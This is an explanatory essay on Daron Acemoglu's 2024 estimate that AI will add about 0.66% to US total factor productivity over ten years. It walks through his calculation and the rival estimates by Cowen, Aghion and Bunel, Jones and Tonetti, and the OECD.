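# Acemoglu's low estimate of AI's effect on productivity: the criticisms and the defences

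## How Acemoglu reached his figure in 2024

In April 2024 Daron Acemoglu, an economist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and one of that year's Nobel laureates, estimated that artificial intelligence would raise total factor productivity (TFP) in the United States by a total of no more than about 0.7% over ten years, or less than a tenth of a percentage point a year. TFP is output per unit of labour and capital combined, so it rises when output grows faster than extra workers and machines can explain.

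Banks and consultancies were forecasting much larger gains at the time, and economists have argued about Acemoglu's number ever since. Some object to what his method leaves out, while others accept the method but dispute the inputs. Both objections depend on details of the calculation, which is short enough to do by hand.

### The forecasts he was answering

*The simple macroeconomics of AI* (Acemoglu 2024) singles out two forecasts. The bank Goldman Sachs had predicted a 7% rise in global GDP and an extra 1.5 percentage points a year of US productivity growth over ten years. The consultancy McKinsey, as Acemoglu cites it, had estimated that AI and other automation would add 1.5 to 3.4 percentage points to annual GDP growth in advanced economies.

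The original forecasts are more guarded than that. *The Potentially Large Effects of Artificial Intelligence on Economic Growth*, published in March 2023 by Hatzius, Briggs and colleagues at Goldman Sachs, gives its 1.5 points for labour productivity. This is output per hour worked, which rises with TFP but also when workers get more capital to work with. The ten years in the estimate start only once about half of businesses have adopted generative AI, the kind that produces text, images and code. The electric motor and the personal computer reached that point about twenty years after they were invented. The Goldman scenarios ranged from 0.3 to 3.0 points a year, and Hatzius and his colleagues thought the effect too uncertain to include in the bank's baseline forecasts. McKinsey's *The economic potential of generative AI*, also from 2023, gives a range of 0.5 to 3.4 points a year through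 2040 for all automation technologies together, with generative AI contributing 0.1 to 0.6 of those points.

### Tasks and Hulten's theorem

Acemoglu uses a task-based model that he had built over several years with the economist Pascual Restrepo. Producing anything requires many tasks, and either labour or capital (which includes software) does each task, whichever costs less. AI can enter this economy through four channels:

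- Automation: AI takes a task over from workers and does it more cheaply. Simple writing, translation and classification are his examples.
- Task complementarity: workers keep the task but do it better, because AI gives them information or handles part of the job and lets them concentrate on the rest.
- Deepening of automation: machines get better or cheaper at tasks they already do, such as inventory control.
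- New tasks: people start doing or making things that did not exist before.

Acemoglu counts automation and task complementarity in his estimate. He leaves out the deepening of automation because generative AI affects different tasks from those that robots and older software took over. He discusses new tasks but excludes them because they are hard to measure and he thinks the industry is not pursuing the useful ones. He also excludes AI's effect on science, which he thinks is unlikely to be large within ten years.

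Acemoglu uses Hulten's theorem, which Charles Hulten published in 1978, to get from single tasks to the whole economy. Under the theorem, a small cost saving in one activity raises aggregate TFP by that saving times the activity's share of GDP. If bookkeeping makes up 2% of GDP and its cost falls by 10%, TFP rises by 0.2%.

It may seem odd that nothing else matters. Cheaper bookkeeping ought to set off all sorts of further changes, as firms move staff around and prices adjust. But in a competitive economy workers and machines are already where they earn the most, so shifting a few of them from one task to another gains next to nothing. For a small change in technology these knock-on effects are second-order, and what remains is a sum over tasks, with each task's percentage saving weighted by its share of GDP. Acemoglu writes it in a form that needs only an average:

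TFP gain = share of GDP in affected tasks × average cost saving in those tasks

The theorem requires competitive markets, constant returns to scale and small changes, but no particular assumption about how labour and capital combine within a task. It applies whether a saving comes from automation or from complementarity, which helps because the available studies do not separate the two. Acemoglu therefore needs two numbers, and he warns that nobody can estimate either accurately.

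### How much of GDP AI will affect

Acemoglu's estimate of the share of GDP starts from a study of exposure, the share of tasks that AI could in principle perform or speed up substantially. Eloundou and colleagues had GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, assess 19,265 task descriptions from O*NET, a US database of what each occupation involves. One of their indices grades tasks by how much of each task AI could take on: none, a quarter, half, three quarters or all. The grades allow for software that developers might later build on top of language models, as well as what the models could do alone at the time.

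Acemoglu sets to zero every task with half or fewer of its activities within AI's reach. He groups the remaining tasks into occupations, weights each occupation by its share of US wages, and arrives at 20% of the wage bill. He treats this figure as if it were a share of GDP.

Exposure measures which tasks AI could do, but not when firms could profitably use it to do them. To estimate that, Acemoglu uses a study by Svanberg and colleagues of computer vision, the branch of AI that interprets images. They estimated that firms could profitably automate 23% of the tasks exposed to computer vision within ten years; in the rest, AI would cost more than it saved. Acemoglu applies the 23% to all exposed tasks, including writing and programming. He concedes that this is "not an innocuous step" but says he had no comparable estimate for other kinds of AI. Multiplying the 20% of GDP in exposed tasks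 by 23% gives 4.6% of GDP.

### How much AI will save

The cost savings come from experiments. Acemoglu describes three, each comparing people who had an AI tool with people who did not.

Noy and Zhang recruited white-collar workers online and gave them 20- to 30-minute writing tasks, such as press releases and short reports, chosen to resemble work in their own occupations. Those with access to ChatGPT 3.5 finished 40% faster, and graders scored their work 18% higher. Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond studied a company as it introduced a custom-built AI assistant for its customer service staff. Staff with the assistant resolved customers' problems about 14% faster, while customers' ratings of quality fell by a small and statistically insignificant amount. The best fifth of the staff gained nothing. Acemoglu knew of no other careful experiment with generative AI inside a working business.

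Peng and colleagues found the largest effect. They asked freelance programmers to write a web server in JavaScript, and those given GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant, finished 55.8% faster. Acemoglu keeps this result out of his baseline because he doubts that the gain would carry over to other occupations. The task was narrow and well defined, and Copilot's developers had trained it extensively on that kind of code.

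That leaves 40% and 14%, which average 27%. He treats the gain in speed as a saving in labour cost and ignores the changes in quality. Labour is only part of a task's cost, so he multiplies the 27% by labour's share of costs in the industries where exposed tasks occur, which is 0.535. This gives an overall saving of 14.4%.

The whole calculation fits in three lines:

- Share of GDP affected: 0.20 × 0.23 = 0.046
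- Average cost saving: 0.27 × 0.535 = 0.144
- TFP gain over ten years: 0.046 × 0.144 = 0.0066, or 0.66%

Acemoglu puts the yearly equivalent at about 0.064 percentage points.

In Acemoglu's draft of April 2024, the result was 0.71%, or "less than 0.55%" after allowing for harder tasks. In the article that *Economic Policy* published online later in 2024 and in print in 2025, the two numbers are 0.66% and 0.53%. Walsh's *A new look at the economics of AI*, a summary for MIT's business school, repeats the draft's rounded figure of 0.7%, along with a GDP gain of 1.1% to 1.8%. A different labour share probably explains the change. The published article gives an average labour share of 0.576 across all industries, before any adjustment for exposure, and using that instead of 0.535 brings the result back to about 0.7%.

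### How far the figure moves

Acemoglu also tries two more generous inputs. If he adds the programming experiment to the average, labour savings rise from 27% to 36% and the TFP gain rises to 0.89%. If he instead assumes that the cost of computer vision falls by 10% a year, which he considers aggressive, firms can profitably use AI in 30% of exposed tasks. That brings the affected share of GDP to about 6% and the TFP gain to about 0.9%. Making both changes would give a gain of roughly 1.2%.

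Only a much bigger change would move the estimate out of this range. If AI became profitable within the decade in every exposed task, which together account for 20% of GDP, and the average saving stayed the same, the formula would give 2.9% over ten years, still under 0.3 points a year. Acemoglu says that only a larger share of affected tasks would make a sizable difference, and to estimate that share he had to borrow a number from computer vision.

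### Easy and hard tasks

He also argues that the experiments overstate AI's benefits because the researchers studied tasks that suit it. An "easy-to-learn" task has a reliable, observable measure of success and a simple link between action and outcome. Examples include boiling an egg and checking the identity of someone locked out of an account. A "hard-to-learn" task lacks these features, and the right action depends heavily on context. His example is finding the cause of a persistent cough. Many conditions could be responsible, past events interact, and there is no large, well-kept record of which diagnoses were correct.

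Acemoglu classes tasks as easy-to-learn or hard-to-learn according to how an AI system can learn them, not how difficult people find them. Where success is visible, a model can learn from results, and sometimes finds methods that people had missed. Without a clear measure of success, it has to learn mostly by imitating people, and has no easy way to identify the experts among them. Acemoglu expects such a model to perform about as well as the average human, which leaves little to gain. Some programming is easy-to-learn even though it takes a person years of training, and AI saves the most money on such tasks.

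To sort the 4,089 exposed tasks into easy and hard, Acemoglu and a research assistant began with the wording of the task descriptions. They treated "compute", "transcribe" and "record" as signs of an easy task, and "advise", "diagnose" and "care" as signs of a hard one. They also classified the broader work activity to which each task belongs, labelled 500 tasks by hand, and trained a statistical model to extend those judgements to the rest. The model estimated a 98% chance that "maintaining equipment service records" was easy, and about a 10% chance for interviewing credit card applicants. Weighted by wages, 73% of exposed work was classed as easy.

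Nobody had measured AI's savings in hard tasks, so Acemoglu assumes a figure. He halves the 14% saving from the customer service study because he expects many hard tasks to be tougher for AI than simpler customer service work. This gives a saving of 7% of labour costs, or 3.7% of costs overall. Easy tasks make up 3.3% of GDP and keep the 14.4% overall saving. Hard tasks make up the other 1.3% and get the 3.7% saving, which lowers the estimated TFP gain to 0.53%.

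The 7% is a guess, but it has little effect on the estimate. With no savings in hard tasks, the estimate would be a little under 0.5%, and with the full savings it would return to 0.66%. It therefore stays well below 1% even without the distinction between easy and hard tasks.

### From productivity to GDP

GDP should rise by more than TFP, because higher productivity encourages investment and the extra capital adds to output. Acemoglu first assumes that capital grows in step with output. The GDP gain is then the TFP gain divided by one minus capital's share of income. With a capital share of 0.43, this means multiplying the TFP gain by about 1.75, which gives a GDP gain over ten years of 0.93% with the hard-task adjustment and 1.16% without it.

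He then allows for a larger investment boom, of the kind his earlier work with Restrepo associates with automation, and assumes that all of it happens within the decade. This raises his estimate of the GDP increase to 1.4% with the adjustment and 1.56% without it. He does not count the extra GDP from the larger boom as a further benefit to consumers, because the additional investment comes out of what they could have consumed.

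These GDP figures are the ones to compare with Goldman Sachs's forecast. Acemoglu's model keeps the supply of labour fixed, so a gain in GDP is also a gain in output per worker, which is close to what Hatzius and colleagues were forecasting. Their 1.5 points a year compound to about 16% over a decade, at least ten times his 0.9% to 1.6%. The gap is smaller than the one between 16% and his TFP figure, and the two decades start at different times. Acemoglu's estimate is much closer to McKinsey's than the quoted 1.5 to 3.4 points suggest. His GDP gain works out at roughly 0.1 to 0.16 points a year, which is at the bottom of McKinsey's range for generative AI alone.

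### Why he calls it an upper bound

Besides the hard tasks, Acemoglu has other reasons for presenting 0.66% as the most that AI is likely to add, including slow adoption. He cites survey work he took part in, which found that fewer than 1.5% of US businesses had invested in AI in 2019. Small and medium-sized firms do much of the work that AI could affect, and he does not expect them to adopt it quickly. If they don't, the share of GDP affected will be well below 4.6%.

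Firms that do adopt AI face adjustment costs, because reorganising around a new technology is slow and expensive and has to happen before the technology pays. Economists call the resulting path of productivity a J-curve, because productivity stays flat or falls before it rises. Acemoglu cites a 1997 estimate by Greenwood and Yorukoglu that the flat stretch lasts at least twenty years for digital technologies. On that timetable, a 14.4% saving within ten years looks too high. He doesn't quantify either problem, so his 0.66% figure leaves out both, and both are reasons to expect a smaller gain.

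The bound applies only to the two channels he counts, in which AI takes over tasks that workers now do or helps workers do them better. Walsh reports that Acemoglu named two developments in the draft that could change the estimate considerably: a larger share of affected tasks, and AI models that make new discoveries, such as materials or drugs.

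## Objections to what the model leaves out

Critics began responding in April 2024, when Acemoglu's paper was still a draft. That month Tyler Cowen, an economist at George Mason University, criticised it on his blog, Marginal Revolution, in a post with the same title as the paper. Cowen thought an increase of 0.71 percentage points was plausible, apparently meaning an addition to annual TFP growth. Acemoglu's 0.71% was the total over ten years, so Cowen's figure was roughly ten times as large. But Cowen mainly objected to the method, which he called "misleading altogether".

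### Cowen's case against the method

Cowen's most important point is that the estimate leaves out new goods. Economists can treat a product that does not exist yet as one with an infinite price, since nobody can buy it. When it appears, buyers gain the difference between the most they would have paid and what they do pay. This can be far more than they gain when an existing product gets a few per cent cheaper, though it depends on how good the existing substitutes were. His example was Character.ai, a service that lets people chat with invented characters. Acemoglu's formula leaves out such products because it weights each saving by a task's current share of GDP, and a product nobody makes yet has a share of zero.

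The objection is stronger against the formula as a measure of AI's benefits than against the TFP figure itself. Much of what people gain from a new consumer product never enters GDP, especially if the product is free. Luis Garicano of the London School of Economics argued in slides for a central bankers' conference (Garicano 2024, *Macroeconomics of AI*) that people who solve their own problems with AI are better off, but GDP can fall because they stop paying for help. But new products that firms buy do raise TFP if they lower firms' costs, and Acemoglu leaves those out too.

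Cowen also objects that the core model has only one good. This matters less by itself, because Hulten's theorem works in an economy with many industries, and Acemoglu says in a footnote that versions of the model with several sectors give much the same results. But a single good does rule out variety, since people can have more of it but never a different product, so the objection is again about the absence of new goods.

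The model also leaves out competition between firms. When countries open up to trade, much of the benefit comes from the least productive firms shrinking or closing while better ones take over their workers and customers. Cowen expects the same from AI. Acemoglu's model excludes this gain because it relies on Hulten's theorem, which assumes an efficient economy. In real economies, badly run firms can survive for years, so a technology that drove them out could raise productivity by more than the savings on individual tasks. Cowen does not estimate how much more. The experiments Acemoglu used give some reason to doubt this effect, because the weaker workers gained the most from AI. If the same is true of firms, AI could help the weak ones survive.

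Cowen and Acemoglu also disagree about how to measure welfare. Acemoglu judges the benefit to consumers by TFP rather than GDP. Cowen answers that welfare is the sum of consumer surplus (what buyers gain above the price they pay) and producer surplus (what sellers gain above their costs), and that TFP is not enough to measure it. Acemoglu is right within his model, where people care only about consumption, which rises in proportion to TFP, by about 1.16% in his main estimate. But TFP is no longer a reliable guide once products can be new or free, and Cowen counts this against the model.

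The ten-year limit is easier to defend. Acemoglu was answering forecasts for roughly the next decade, and he states his horizon openly. Cowen replies that if large gains arrive in years ten to fifteen, the paper will have misled its readers even though its words were accurate. That is a fair warning against treating 0.66% as a final judgment on AI, but it doesn't make the ten-year figure wrong. Cowen's objection to Acemoglu's exclusion of science is stronger, because new science is hard to separate from ordinary productivity growth. Better software engineering might count as either, and Cowen thought some of it had already arrived.

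Cowen also doubted that the model could reproduce how much TFP growth has varied in the past. If he is right, forces outside the formula must drive much of TFP, though AI won't necessarily be one of them. He granted that the optimists had not shown large gains either.

### Why Acemoglu left out new tasks

Acemoglu does not think new tasks are unimportant. He writes that they could add more to productivity than the savings he counts, and that new tasks and products mattered for electricity and the internet. In his framework the category also covers firms that reorganise production around a new technology, so he is excluding a good deal. He gives three reasons:

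- New tasks are hard to measure, and the exposure studies he relies on do not cover them.
- The AI industry is not giving them its attention. Its priorities are automation and making money from personal data, for instance through search and advertising.
- Useful new tasks may require new institutions, policies and regulations.

The formula leaves out new tasks because their effect is hard to measure, but that is no reason to expect the effect to be small, and Cowen noticed that Acemoglu never says it will be. The need for new institutions is a reason to expect delay. It answers Cowen's objection for products that depend on such institutions, as the classroom tools Acemoglu would like to see probably do, but not for products that people can simply download.

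Only the claim about the industry's priorities bears directly on how much new tasks will add within ten years. Acemoglu supports it by citing his own earlier work, and Cowen thinks it plainly wrong. Acemoglu agrees with Cowen that much bigger gains are available. He thinks they could come, for example, from tools that give electricians and nurses reliable information about the problem in front of them, but he doesn't expect developers to build such tools unless the industry changes direction.

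### New tasks that do harm

Acemoglu also argues that some new tasks will raise GDP while making people worse off, and he tries to estimate the harm. He starts from an experiment in which Leonardo Bursztyn and colleagues asked college students about TikTok and Instagram. On average, users wanted $53 a month to give up a platform while others stayed on it, but would have paid $19 a month to get everyone in their network off it.

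Acemoglu supposes that a platform could collect the full $53 from each user, who would then be $19 worse off than if the platform did not exist. That is a loss of 36 cents for each dollar of revenue (19 ÷ 53 = 0.36). He estimates the size of the harmful activity by adding the revenues of Meta, Alphabet, Snapchat, TikTok and X, about 1.64% of US GDP, to spending on IT security and an allowance for attackers' spending. The total is about 2% of GDP. GDP would therefore rise by 2% while welfare fell by 0.02 × 0.36 = 0.0072, or 0.72%. One passage in the published article misprints this as 0.072%.

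A loss of that size would cancel more than half of the 1.16% rise in consumption that Acemoglu's model implies. But he does not subtract it from his estimate, and he calls the numbers "merely suggestive". The 2% assumes that AI will create new harmful business as large as today's social media, search advertising and IT security combined. He acknowledges that only part of the advertising is manipulative. He also divides Meta's and Alphabet's worldwide revenues by US GDP alone.

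Cowen objected that the paper has no evidence that most new AI products will be harmful. He also doubted that people use AI for the reason the students used social media, and asked whether anyone feels obliged to use an image generator because their friends do. The calculation shows well how GDP can rise while welfare falls, but it is not evidence against the complaint that the estimate omits useful new products.

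### Weak competition and slow adoption

Acemoglu presented the draft, then called *The simple macroeconomics of transformative AI*, in Brussels in April 2024 to the panel of *Economic Policy*, the journal that later published it. Benoît Cœuré (2024), the head of France's competition authority and one of the two discussants, asked in his comments what could push the productivity gain below 0.7%.

Cœuré pointed out that the gains Acemoglu estimates depend on AI developers continuing to innovate and on other businesses adopting their products. Weak competition threatens both. Large technology companies already control much of the data, computing power and cloud services that developers need, and he thought it rare for incumbents to control a potentially disruptive technology so early. These companies might make it hard for customers to switch between AI providers, which would slow adoption.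 He was more hopeful about the market for services built on the models, because running a model costs much less than training one and specialised uses need specialised data.

In Acemoglu's formula, slower adoption would shrink the 4.6% of GDP that AI affects, and high prices for AI would reduce what its users save. Cœuré did not quantify either risk. He also thought the estimate was low enough that the actual effect could turn out to be larger. Cowen was counting on competition to drive out weak firms, but Cœuré worried that there might not be enough of it.

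The other discussant, David Hémous, stressed how uncertain all the predictions are (*David Hémous discussion of: The simple macroeconomics of AI*, 2025). Nobody knows how fast AI will spread, how much it will improve tasks that machines already do, or whether it will change the way innovation happens. Acemoglu's estimate leaves out the last two.

### Machines that keep improving

Hulten's theorem estimates the productivity gain from a single small fall in costs. Acemoglu's figure of a 27% labour saving comes from early tools such as ChatGPT 3.5, but he applies it to the whole decade. If the tools keep improving, the saving should grow.

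In *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (2026), the Stanford economists Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti study automation using a task-based model much like Acemoglu's. When technology improves gradually, a firm automates a task once a machine can do it as cheaply as a worker, so the switch saves nothing at first. The savings come later because machines improve faster than people, by at least 3 percentage points a year in the sectors Jones and Tonetti studied. Suppose a firm switches a piece of bookkeeping from a clerk to a program when either would cost $100. If the program's productivity then grows 3 percentage points a year faster than the clerk's would have, after ten years the work costs about a quarter less than it would with the clerk.

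Jones and Tonetti estimate that if American businesses had automated no further tasks after 1950, 87% of the TFP growth between then and 2023 would have been lost. The measurement behind this is weak because they asked ChatGPT how much firms had automated and when, a step they call "heroic". If the true rate was half what ChatGPT reported, their minimum estimate of the gap between machines and people in private business falls from 3.6 points a year to 0.1.

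Even so, they have found a real gap in Acemoglu's calculation. Their model also gives a way of judging how large it could be. Tasks in the model are complements, meaning that the economy needs all of them and more of one cannot easily make up for a shortage of another. Jones and Tonetti call the scarce tasks "weak links". They work out what would happen if machines became infinitely productive at some tasks while the output of all the others stayed the same:

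GDP after ÷ GDP before = (1 ÷ (1 − s))^(σ ÷ (1 − σ))

Here s is the share of GDP in the automated tasks. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily one task can stand in for another. Acemoglu uses a value of 0.5, which makes the exponent one. Software accounts for about 2% of GDP, so infinitely productive software would raise GDP by only about 2%. With Acemoglu's share of 4.6%, the same formula gives a gain of about 5%. That is several times his estimate, but far below the roughly 16% that Goldman Sachs's forecast implies over a decade.

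The share of tasks therefore matters more than how well AI does them. If AI became infinitely productive at half the work people do, which is about a third of GDP, the gain would be 50% with Acemoglu's value of σ and 18% with the 0.3 that Jones and Tonetti prefer. These figures are probably too low, because the formula leaves out what displaced workers would produce in other tasks.

Their forecasts vary widely. If machines keep improving at the rate they have across private business, incomes in 2060 will be only 13% higher than if growth had stayed constant. If machines everywhere improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, growth passes 6% a year by 2030 and becomes explosive, with incomes in the model reaching infinity around 2060. But the fast simulation starts from growth of 4.2% a year, and the slow one from 2%. *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), on the blog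 Bayesian Investor, argues that even the fast case is too slow, because it predicts earlier automation than Jones does.

On the slower path, Jones and Tonetti disagree with Acemoglu about where the gains come from, but not much about the next ten years. They also considered adding new varieties of goods, whose omission troubled Cowen most, but this made the model much more complicated and gave many of the same predictions.

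### When AI no longer needs supervision

Garicano objects that AI's effect may not be gradual. In his 2024 slides, he argued that nobody can estimate it without knowing how much computing power will be available and how skilled the AI running on it will be. Acemoglu's method uses neither. Garicano also thinks that looking at existing tasks one by one misses how firms organise knowledge. Junior staff handle routine problems and pass the difficult ones up to experts, whose time is scarce. If AI can solve large numbers of problems, firms can reorganise around it.

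In a December 2025 interview with the research organisation Epoch AI, he said the key question is whether AI can work without supervision. As long as it makes mistakes that a person has to catch, that person's time limits how much gets done, and a lawyer with AI is only a slightly better lawyer. Once AI can do the whole job, that limit disappears, and he expects "a discrete jump". The jump could come in one profession while everyone else still thinks nothing is happening, and he named customer service as a likely early case. If he is right, the 14% saving that Acemoglu took from a customer service company applies only to the period when AI was assisting the staff.

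Garicano gave no date or size for the jump, and he spent much of the interview on what could delay it. A new medicine needs a regulator's approval, and then doctors have to learn to use it. Lawyers' associations may get governments to require a lawyer's signature on every house sale. He thinks people in Silicon Valley underestimate such obstacles because they mostly see AI used in coding, where it works best. A jump also might not show up as growth at first. If legal services became free, they would drop out of GDP, and many lawyers would be out of work until they found something else to do.

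### Faster research

The remaining omission, AI's effect on science, could be the largest. Acemoglu mentions Google DeepMind's work on protein folding and new crystal structures, but does not expect large advances of that kind within the ten years his estimate covers.

Baily, Byrne and colleagues (2025), economists at the Brookings Institution and the Federal Reserve Board, compare generative AI with three older inventions in *Generative AI at the Crossroads*. The light bulb made workers more productive, but the gains stopped once every workplace had electric light. The electric dynamo raised productivity for longer because it led to further innovations, including new factory layouts. The microscope made research itself more efficient, and an invention of that sort can raise the growth rate for a long time.

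Acemoglu's calculation treats AI like the light bulb, an invention that raised productivity growth only until its adoption was complete. Baily and colleagues conclude that AI also has features of the dynamo, which led to further inventions, and the microscope, which made research more productive. Their evidence includes patents and companies' earnings calls. They do not estimate how much AI will add to productivity, and they expect the gains to take time because businesses have been slow to absorb revolutionary technologies in the past. They cite a 2025 McKinsey survey in which more than 80% of firms using generative AI saw no tangible effect on company-wide earnings.

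Successful research can also do little for productivity for years. *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026), a post on the blog Conversable Economist, notes that one of AI's great strengths is working on well-defined problems such as mathematical proofs. But a proof raises TFP only if somebody uses it to make something more cheaply, and much of mathematics has no such use for decades. Medical research has a clearer practical use, but new drugs need years of trials, and much of the benefit would be better health, which TFP hardly measures. *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (Jones 2026) adds that people still have to choose which hypotheses to test, so research has weak links of its own.

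Acemoglu's estimate covers a decade ending in 2034. A discovery made in 2026 has eight years to become a product, reach customers and affect the statistics, and most of the gains from faster research will probably come later. But his estimate is so low that even a small, late effect would change it. If faster research added 0.2 percentage points a year to TFP growth in just the last four years of the decade, the total would be about 0.8%, more than the whole gain he estimated.

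## Other economists put different numbers into the same formula

Two months after Acemoglu's draft appeared, Aghion and Bunel (2024), in *AI and Growth*, estimated that AI would raise TFP by 6.8% over ten years, or 0.68 percentage points a year. Philippe Aghion teaches at the Collège de France and the London School of Economics, and Simon Bunel works at the Banque de France. Their result is ten times Acemoglu's, and they reached it with the same multiplication:

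0.60 × 0.50 × 0.40 × 0.57 = 0.068

The four numbers are the share of GDP in exposed tasks, the profitable share of those tasks, the labour cost savings and the labour share.

| Input | Acemoglu | Aghion and Bunel | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of GDP in exposed tasks | 0.20 | 0.60 | 3.0 |
| Profitable share | 0.23 | 0.50 | 2.2 |
| Labour cost savings | 0.27 | 0.40 | 1.5 |
| Labour share | 0.535 | 0.57 | 1.1 |
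| TFP gain over ten years | 0.66% | 6.8% | 10.3 |

Aghion and Bunel took their labour share of 0.57 from Acemoglu, so it is not a real point of disagreement. The other three inputs account for nearly all of the gap between the estimates, and exposure matters most.

Aghion and Bunel also give a range of 0.07 to 1.24 points a year, found by setting every input to the lowest or highest value they found in the research. They call 0.68 their median estimate, but it comes from one preferred set of inputs and is not the middle of a distribution.

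### Exposed tasks or exposed jobs

The 60% comes from *Labor Market Exposure to AI*, an International Monetary Fund study by Pizzinelli, Panton and colleagues (2023). They started from an index that scores each occupation by how much the abilities it requires overlap with what AI can do, and applied the scores to labour force surveys from six countries, including the United States. The result is a share of workers in exposed occupations, but Aghion and Bunel use it as a share of tasks.

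The difference matters because the experiments measured savings on particular tasks. Management, for example, is a highly exposed occupation, so all of a manager's work counts towards the 60%, including the hours spent calming angry clients. Multiplying that 60% by a saving measured on report-writing applies the saving to all the manager's other work too.

Studies that score tasks directly find much less exposure than 60%. Aghion and Bunel cite the 20% that Acemoglu used and an estimate of 18.5% for advanced countries. With 20% instead of 60%, their formula gives 0.23 points a year.

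Acemoglu's 20% may be too low, though, because he counts no exposure for any task in which AI could do half the work or less. Economists at the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, counted about 35% of work as exposed, using the same ratings by Eloundou and colleagues. With that share, Aghion and Bunel's estimate would be 0.4 points a year. A task-based measure would therefore have given them a result about three to six times Acemoglu's, rather than ten times.

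### Whether AI gets cheaper

Aghion and Bunel's argument about the profitable share is stronger. They point out that Svanberg and colleagues calculated the 23% using costs at the time, so keeping it fixed assumes that AI won't get cheaper for a decade. Even the 10% yearly fall in costs that Acemoglu tried, and called aggressive, raises the share to 30%.

It is harder to say how fast costs will fall. If they halved every year, AI would be profitable in about 80% of exposed tasks within ten years. Aghion and Bunel reject that rate for their main estimate because doubling a chip's power does not halve the cost of using AI. Energy also costs money, and extra computing power brings diminishing returns. They instead use 22% a year, a 2022 estimate of how fast computing was getting cheaper, which gives their figure of 50%.

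But the same objection applies to the 22%. A firm that automates a task also pays people to fit the AI into its systems and check its work, and their wages do not fall with the price of chips. Suppose computing makes up half the cost and only that half gets 22% cheaper each year. After ten years the total cost is down by 46%, equivalent to a steady fall of about 6% a year, which is slower than the rate Acemoglu called aggressive.

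Acemoglu's 23% and Aghion and Bunel's 50% both come from computer vision, which may be a poor guide to other kinds of AI. Aghion and Bunel note that AI has improved faster at recognising speech and handwriting. An office worker can start using a chatbot without anyone building a custom system, so AI could be profitable in far more than 23% of writing tasks.

### How much time AI saves

Aghion and Bunel raise the average from 27% to 40% by putting the programming experiment back in and increasing the gain in customer service from 14% to 25%. They say the customer service staff gained 14% in the first month with the assistant and settled at about 25% after three months. The customer service change is reasonable, because a ten-year forecast should use the gain that people reach once they know the tool. But it only raises the average from 36% to 40%, since Acemoglu already got 36% when he included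 programming.

Later reviews put the average between the two. The OECD economists Filippucci, Gal and Schief, in their *Supplemental Appendix to "Aggregate Productivity Gains from AI"*, list seven experiments with an average gain of 37%, or 31% without the three on coding. They also found that Acemoglu, like Aghion and Bunel, read the experiments inconsistently, because some measured time saved and others measured extra output. Someone who finishes a task in 40% less time can do 67% more tasks in an hour. If every result is expressed as extra output, the average rises to 57%, or 41% without coding.

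All seven experiments took place in 2023 or earlier, and models have improved since. For *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity*, Merali (2025) gave more than 500 consultants, data analysts and managers short professional tasks, and let most of them use one of 13 language models of different ages. Each year of progress in the models cut the time people took by about 8%. The gains were much smaller on tasks that required several steps with other software, such as making a chart in a spreadsheet and emailing it, although participants had only a basic chat window.

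If the time needed for a task kept falling by 8% a year, it would fall by a further 57% over ten years. Combined with Acemoglu's initial 27%, that would bring the total saving to 68%. His formula would then give a TFP gain of about 1.7% over the decade, far more than his 0.66% but only a quarter of Aghion and Bunel's figure. Better tools cannot close the gap unless firms also use them in more of the economy.

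Merali uses Acemoglu's framework to estimate a productivity gain of about 20% over ten years, assuming that models stay cheap to run. This estimate is hard to accept, because with 20% of GDP exposed and a labour share of 0.57, the formula gives a 20% gain only if firms use AI in every exposed task and the average cost saving is 175%. Output per hour can rise by 175%, but a cost saving cannot exceed 100%.

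### The comparison with electricity and computers

Aghion and Bunel also made an estimate without the formula, based on how much faster labour productivity grew during two earlier waves of technology. In Europe it grew by 1.8% a year before the First World War and by 3.1% between 1921 and 1932, as factories reorganised around electric motors. In the United States it grew by 1.4% a year from 1984 to 1995 and by 2.2% from 1996 to 2007, when computers and the internet spread. If AI is comparable to electrification, it should add 1.3 percentage points to annual growth until the whole economy has adopted it. If it is comparable to computers and the internet, it should add 0.8.

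These are gains in labour productivity, so they are not directly comparable with the 0.68 points of TFP. Acemoglu's multiplier of 1.75 would convert the 0.68 into about 1.2 points of labour productivity, which is inside the historical range. But this overlap doesn't confirm either estimate, because the historical method assumes that AI will matter as much as electricity or computers did, which Acemoglu doubts. It also attributes the whole acceleration in each period to the new technology. Its timing is another assumption, since the gains from electricity took about thirty years to arrive, and Aghion and Bunel expect AI's gains soon only because they count from the rise of machine learning in the 1990s.

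### The OECD's estimates

Filippucci, Gal and Schief (2024), in *Miracle or Myth?*, replaced the profitable share with a forecast of how many firms will adopt AI. They estimated that AI would add 0.25 to 0.6 percentage points a year to TFP growth in the United States, or 0.4 to 0.9 points to labour productivity growth.

Filippucci, Gal and Schief (2025) set out the inputs in slides with the same title. Each scenario starts from a 30% gain in exposed tasks. In the cautious scenario, 23% of firms use AI after ten years, and AI can do only what language models could do in 2023. In the optimistic one, 40% of firms use it, and developers have built additional software on top of the models. The OECD's 23% matches Acemoglu's by coincidence, since the OECD's figure is based on how quickly American firms took up earlier technologies.

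The OECD model also allows for links between industries. If AI makes legal advice cheaper, every firm that hires lawyers benefits, which raises the total productivity gain. An effect that economists call Baumol's growth disease works against this. Prices fall in the industries that improve fastest, and those industries shrink as a share of the economy, so their later gains count for less. Makers of computers and electronics in the United States raised their TFP by around 800% between 1995 and 2007, while their share of the economy fell from 2.2% to 1.7%.

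The OECD's figures also exceed Acemoglu's because its economists multiply the task-level gain by exposure and adoption, but not by the labour share. They reason that a worker who finishes early also frees up a desk and a computer, so the saving applies to capital as well as labour. This is plausible for an office that can use the space and equipment for something else. Leaving out the labour share nearly doubles the result. Bontadini, Corrado and colleagues (2025), in *AI as an Innovation in the Method of Innovation*, give a rough version of the OECD's calculation, before counting any links between industries: 30% of tasks exposed, 20% of those automated and a 30% saving, or 0.18 points a year. With Acemoglu's labour share it would be about 0.1.

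The OECD raised its range in 2025. In *Macroeconomic productivity gains from artificial intelligence in G7 economies*, Filippucci, Gal and colleagues estimated a gain of 0.4 to 1.3 points a year for the United States and Britain, this time in labour productivity only. The top of the range rose mainly because they added a scenario in which AI spreads as fast as mobile phones did. Across their scenarios, 30% to about 60% of firms in both countries use AI by 2034. In Italy and Japan, where finance and software make up less of the economy, the gain is 0.2 to 0.8 points. *Aggregate Productivity Gains from Artificial Intelligence*, a 2026 version for 65 American industries, puts the TFP gain at up to 0.9 points a year.

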